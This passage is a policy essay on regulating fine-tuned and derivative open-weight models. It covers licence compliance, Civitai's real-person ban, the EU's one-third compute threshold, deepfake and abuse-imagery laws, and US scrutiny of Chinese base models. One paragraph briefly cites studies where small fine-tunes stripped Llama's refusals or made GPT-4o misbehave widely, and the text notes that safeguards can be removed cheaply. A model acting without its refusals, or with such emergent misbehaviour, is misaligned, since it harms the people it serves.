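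These figures probably overstate how often people break the terms, because they come from labels, and an application's label may describe only the programmer's own code. AI licences often allow that code to carry a different licence as long as the original terms accompany the model. Gemma's terms also let the maker of a derivative add conditions that don't conflict with Google's. In Laufer and colleagues' data, 85% of the pairs kept the parent's licence.

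Still, a user who relies on the label often won't learn about the restrictions. Carelessness seems a more likely cause than defiance, since people also neglect obligations that are easy to meet. Jewitt and colleagues cite an audit in which more than 96% of permissively labelled models and datasets lacked the full licence text that their licences require. Hugging Face could prevent some of these errors by comparing a new model's licence with its parent's at upload, but only if the uploader names the parent.

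### Why developers rarely enforce use restrictions

Copyright binds anyone who copies a protected work, while a contract binds only the people who enter into it. Suppose Ana publishes a model with use restrictions, Ben fine-tunes it and republishes it with an MIT label, and Carla uses Ben's version for something Ana had forbidden. If Ana owns copyright in the weights, she can probably sue Carla for copying them without permission. If she doesn't, she may have a claim against Ben for breach of contract, but Carla never agreed to her terms.

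Copyright normally requires a human author, and a training program, not a person, sets the value of each weight. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) therefore argues that developers probably do not own copyright in their models' weights. Courts have not settled the question.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites a further objection to licences like OpenRAIL. These licences require Ben to pass the restrictions on to Carla, but they don't require him to act if she ignores them, and Ana may have no right to act in his place. Ana would also have to find out what Carla was doing on a computer that Ana cannot inspect.

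Licence terms aimed at successful companies have a better chance of working, because these companies have customers, money and a reputation to protect. Moonshot AI released its earlier Kimi K2 under a *Modified MIT License* (2025). The licence's one unusual condition is that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the model's name.

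In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched its model Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer found a reference to Kimi in data from Cursor's servers, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Anysphere then confirmed that it had used Kimi, and one of its founders admitted that the announcement should have said so. Moonshot said that Anysphere had permission through a commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models.

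Moonshot considered the use authorised, so it was not enforcing its licence. But the case shows that embarrassment can make a large company disclose within days which base model it used, though an anonymous uploader has much less reputation to lose.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

A platform can delete a model without owning its copyright or knowing its maker's real name. Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts. Civitai had a similar rule for images, but it long allowed users to upload adapters that reproduced a real person's face, such as an actress's, as long as the example pictures were not sexual.

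In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, whether sexual or not. It mentioned new laws, but the immediate reason was that card payment processors had objected to its content. Civitai said it needed the change to continue talks with possible replacement processors. Its existing card processor stopped serving it that month anyway.

The payment companies got Civitai to impose a ban, which the women in the pictures had not managed to do, because Civitai depended on a few suppliers that could each do without its business. This kind of pressure works quickly and doesn't require anyone to identify thousands of uploaders, but it is crude. The ban covered a comedian's harmless parody as well as material for fake pornography, and users had no court or regulator to appeal to. Payment pressure also has no effect on people who exchange free files over private channels.

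Many of the adapters reappeared elsewhere. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had organised an archive on the chat service Discord and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is equal to about 15% of the number of "Celebrity" models Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier. Others may have survived on private drives or smaller sites.

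The ban therefore failed to remove the adapters from circulation, but it probably reduced their use. Someone browsing Civitai for a drawing style could no longer come across an adapter of a celebrity, and finding one in the archive took more effort. This matters because far more people downloaded these adapters than made them. Nobody has published download figures from before and after the ban, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

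### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. When the Act passed, it was unclear whether someone who fine-tuned a model also became a provider.

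The European Commission (2025) answered this in guidelines that July. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The Commission counts computation in operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. One of its methods uses a common approximation for full training:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

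The 6 comes from two operations per weight for each of the three calculations in full training: the output, the error signal and the gradient. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the total is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³.

Training an adapter skips the gradient calculation for the frozen weights, so it takes about 4 operations per weight and token. For a model with 8 billion weights, training on 10 million tokens takes 4 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is about 1/750,000 of the threshold. The adapter's maker would have to train on 7.5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That would cost $3.3 million at the $0.44 per million tokens that Thinking Machines charges for a model of similar size.

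The European Commission intended to exempt nearly everyone who modifies a model. Its *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that their duties then cover only the modification. These providers must document their own changes and new training data, but not the original developer's work.

Some companies do exceed the threshold. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports an Anysphere executive's statement that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Anysphere's own training therefore used about three times as much computation as Moonshot's, or nine times the threshold. If Anysphere offers the model in the EU, it counts as a provider under the guidelines.

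#### When nobody knows the original figure

Many developers don't publish how much computation they used. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary by lawyers, notes that this makes the rule hard to apply. If modifiers can neither find nor estimate the figure, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For most models, it is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵.

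The substitute threshold can be much stricter than the true one. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, it is about a seventh as high. RadixArk's work on Qwen3.8-27B took about 62,000 card-hours on H200s, each of which can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second. At full speed, that would be 2.2 × 10²³ operations. Training never runs at full speed, but 15% of that speed would be enough to reach the substitute threshold.

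A company in RadixArk's position might therefore acquire the duties only because Alibaba hadn't published enough information to estimate the original computation. This gives modifiers a reason to prefer well-documented base models. The result is strange because Alibaba's secrecy doesn't change what RadixArk did to the model.

#### The rule since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

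Enforcement has begun, but the Commission's explanation of the rule still exempts ordinary adapter makers. Enforcement matters most for companies like Anysphere, which can no longer treat the base model's developer as the only provider.

The Act also exempts providers from some of the documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. The guidelines do not count a licence as free and open-source if it bans commercial use or requires large users to seek permission. A developer that adds a limit like Meta's, set at 700 million monthly users, therefore loses the exemption, which is one reason to choose Apache 2.0.

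### Is computation a good measure of change?

A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour drastically. Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama's refusals by training it on 100 ordinary examples. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a few thousand bad examples, which made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Merging two models can also change them considerably, without any training. None of this work would come near the one-third threshold.

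Extensive training can also have little effect on a model's safety. Under the guidelines, a company that spent millions of dollars making a model slightly better at tax law would become a provider, while somebody who removed the model's refusals for a few dollars would not.

The best argument for the rule is that the amount of computation modifiers use indicates whether they can afford to comply. Anyone able to pay for 2.4 × 10²³ operations can also pay someone to write documentation. Modifiers can calculate the figure before they start, and an official can check it against hardware records and invoices. A rule based on how much the model's behaviour had changed would require every hobbyist to test for the change, and the results would depend on which questions they asked the model.

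A threshold based on computation is therefore reasonable for duties like documentation, whose burden should depend on a company's resources, but it is a poor way to find dangerous derivatives.

Lawmakers in California chose fixed limits instead of a fraction. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have treated a fine-tuner as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, but the governor vetoed it. The state's later frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts a developer's own later fine-tuning towards the total. A fixed limit is easier to apply when nobody knows how many operations the original training used. But even the lower limit is about 40 times the number used to train the 8-billion-parameter model, so nobody who adapts a small model is likely to reach it.

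### Laws on abuse imagery and deepfakes

Criminal law can instead depend on what a model was made to do. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to create images of child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence would cover tools of any size, so a 5 MB adapter trained on pictures of a victim would count, although the general image model it modifies would not.

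British law already covered the images, including realistic ones made by computer. The new offence lets the police act when they find the adapter but no images. This helps against offenders who trade models on dark web forums, because they can delete the images after viewing them and generate more later.

When the person depicted is an adult, British law covers the images rather than the models. Sharing a fake intimate image of someone without their consent has been a specific offence since January 2024, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create one or ask someone else to create one. An adapter that reproduces a woman's face can have innocent uses, so it is harder to prove what its maker intended than it is with a tool that produces abuse images.

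In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers published images but not adapter files, so a person can use it to have a fake picture of themselves removed, but not the adapter that produced it. Anyone who has the adapter can make another picture.

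American constitutional law also limits bans on possession. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for privately possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The judge allowed charges of producing and distributing the images to go ahead, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal. Under the judge's reasoning, a British-style offence of possessing an adapter might be hard to defend in an American court, at least if the adapter was made without pictures of real children.

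### American companies and Chinese base models

Other American proposals are about where a model comes from. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. The chairs warn that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

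The report examines three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives these details:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.
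- Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned about the Chinese base model only from an outside developer.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. A government would learn little from payments or contracts about how widely American companies use these models.

The chairs compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. The evidence from DoorDash only partly supports this comparison. Six months is a long time to replace one component, but most of DoorDash's uses were easy to switch, and replacing software doesn't require removing physical equipment. The committees also acknowledge that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending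 users' data to China.

The remaining risk is that a model itself behaves badly, for example by writing insecure code in certain situations. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could pass on such a flaw without noticing. Flaws in American models could be passed on in the same way, but the chairs believe that the Chinese government could influence Chinese developers.

The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The recommendations, which are not law, include funding American open-weight models, barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models behind a product.

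A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would need a rule for derivatives. Composer 2 has a Chinese base model, but three quarters of the computation behind it was American, and under the EU's guidelines its American maker is the provider of a new model. An official worried about hidden flaws could still reasonably call it Chinese, because further training doesn't reliably remove everything the base model learned. If the ban covered every model with a Chinese ancestor, it would exclude a large share of new open models, since Qwen alone accounted for most new language-model derivatives in early 2026.

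The bill of materials is less disruptive and would also help with models from outside China. A bank could use it to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its systems. But it depends on companies telling the truth, and outsiders can't compare weights that a company keeps on its own servers. A false entry might be discovered only by luck, as Composer 2's origin was.

Other officials and legislators prefer to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill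 to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Feng's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026) describes how calls for an outright ban had already divided Silicon Valley in July, after the release of Kimi K3.

### Would bans mostly bind the law-abiding?

Critics of all these measures argue that only honest people will obey them. If Congress banned Chinese models, for example, Airbnb would replace Qwen at some cost, while a criminal would keep using the copy already on their computer.

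The House report describes how, in September and October 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions using an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An attacker willing to risk the punishment for breaking into a bank would hardly worry about a model's licence. The House Homeland Security Committee also notes that people can remove the safeguards from the latest model by Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

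The objection is much weaker for deepfakes. Many people who made adapters of celebrities published them openly on Civitai under a regular account, and half of those accounts had uploaded only one. They look more like hobbyists who thought this was allowed than determined criminals. Some would probably stop if it became illegal, and many of their users would not bother to search private forums for a replacement.

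Offenders who trade abuse imagery are more determined, and some already avoid cloud services to escape detection. A ban on the models won't deter all of them, but it gives police grounds to arrest someone who has one and platforms a clear reason to remove it. Laws against possessing abuse images work the same way, and few people would repeal those laws just because some offenders ignore them.

Bans can also hinder people trying to prevent harm. A developer may have to create illegal images to find out whether its image model can produce abuse imagery. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers, including developers and child protection charities, do this legally. A similar exception would help researchers who make harmful fine-tunes to test a language model before its release.

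How well a rule works depends on how many people have to break it before someone gets hurt. If a ban persuaded nine out of ten makers of deepfake adapters to stop, there would probably be fewer female victims, even though the remaining makers could still supply many users. But a ban on building a dangerous cyberattack tool from an open model might not prevent harm even if nine out of ten people able to build it complied, because one person who didn't could still build it and share it.
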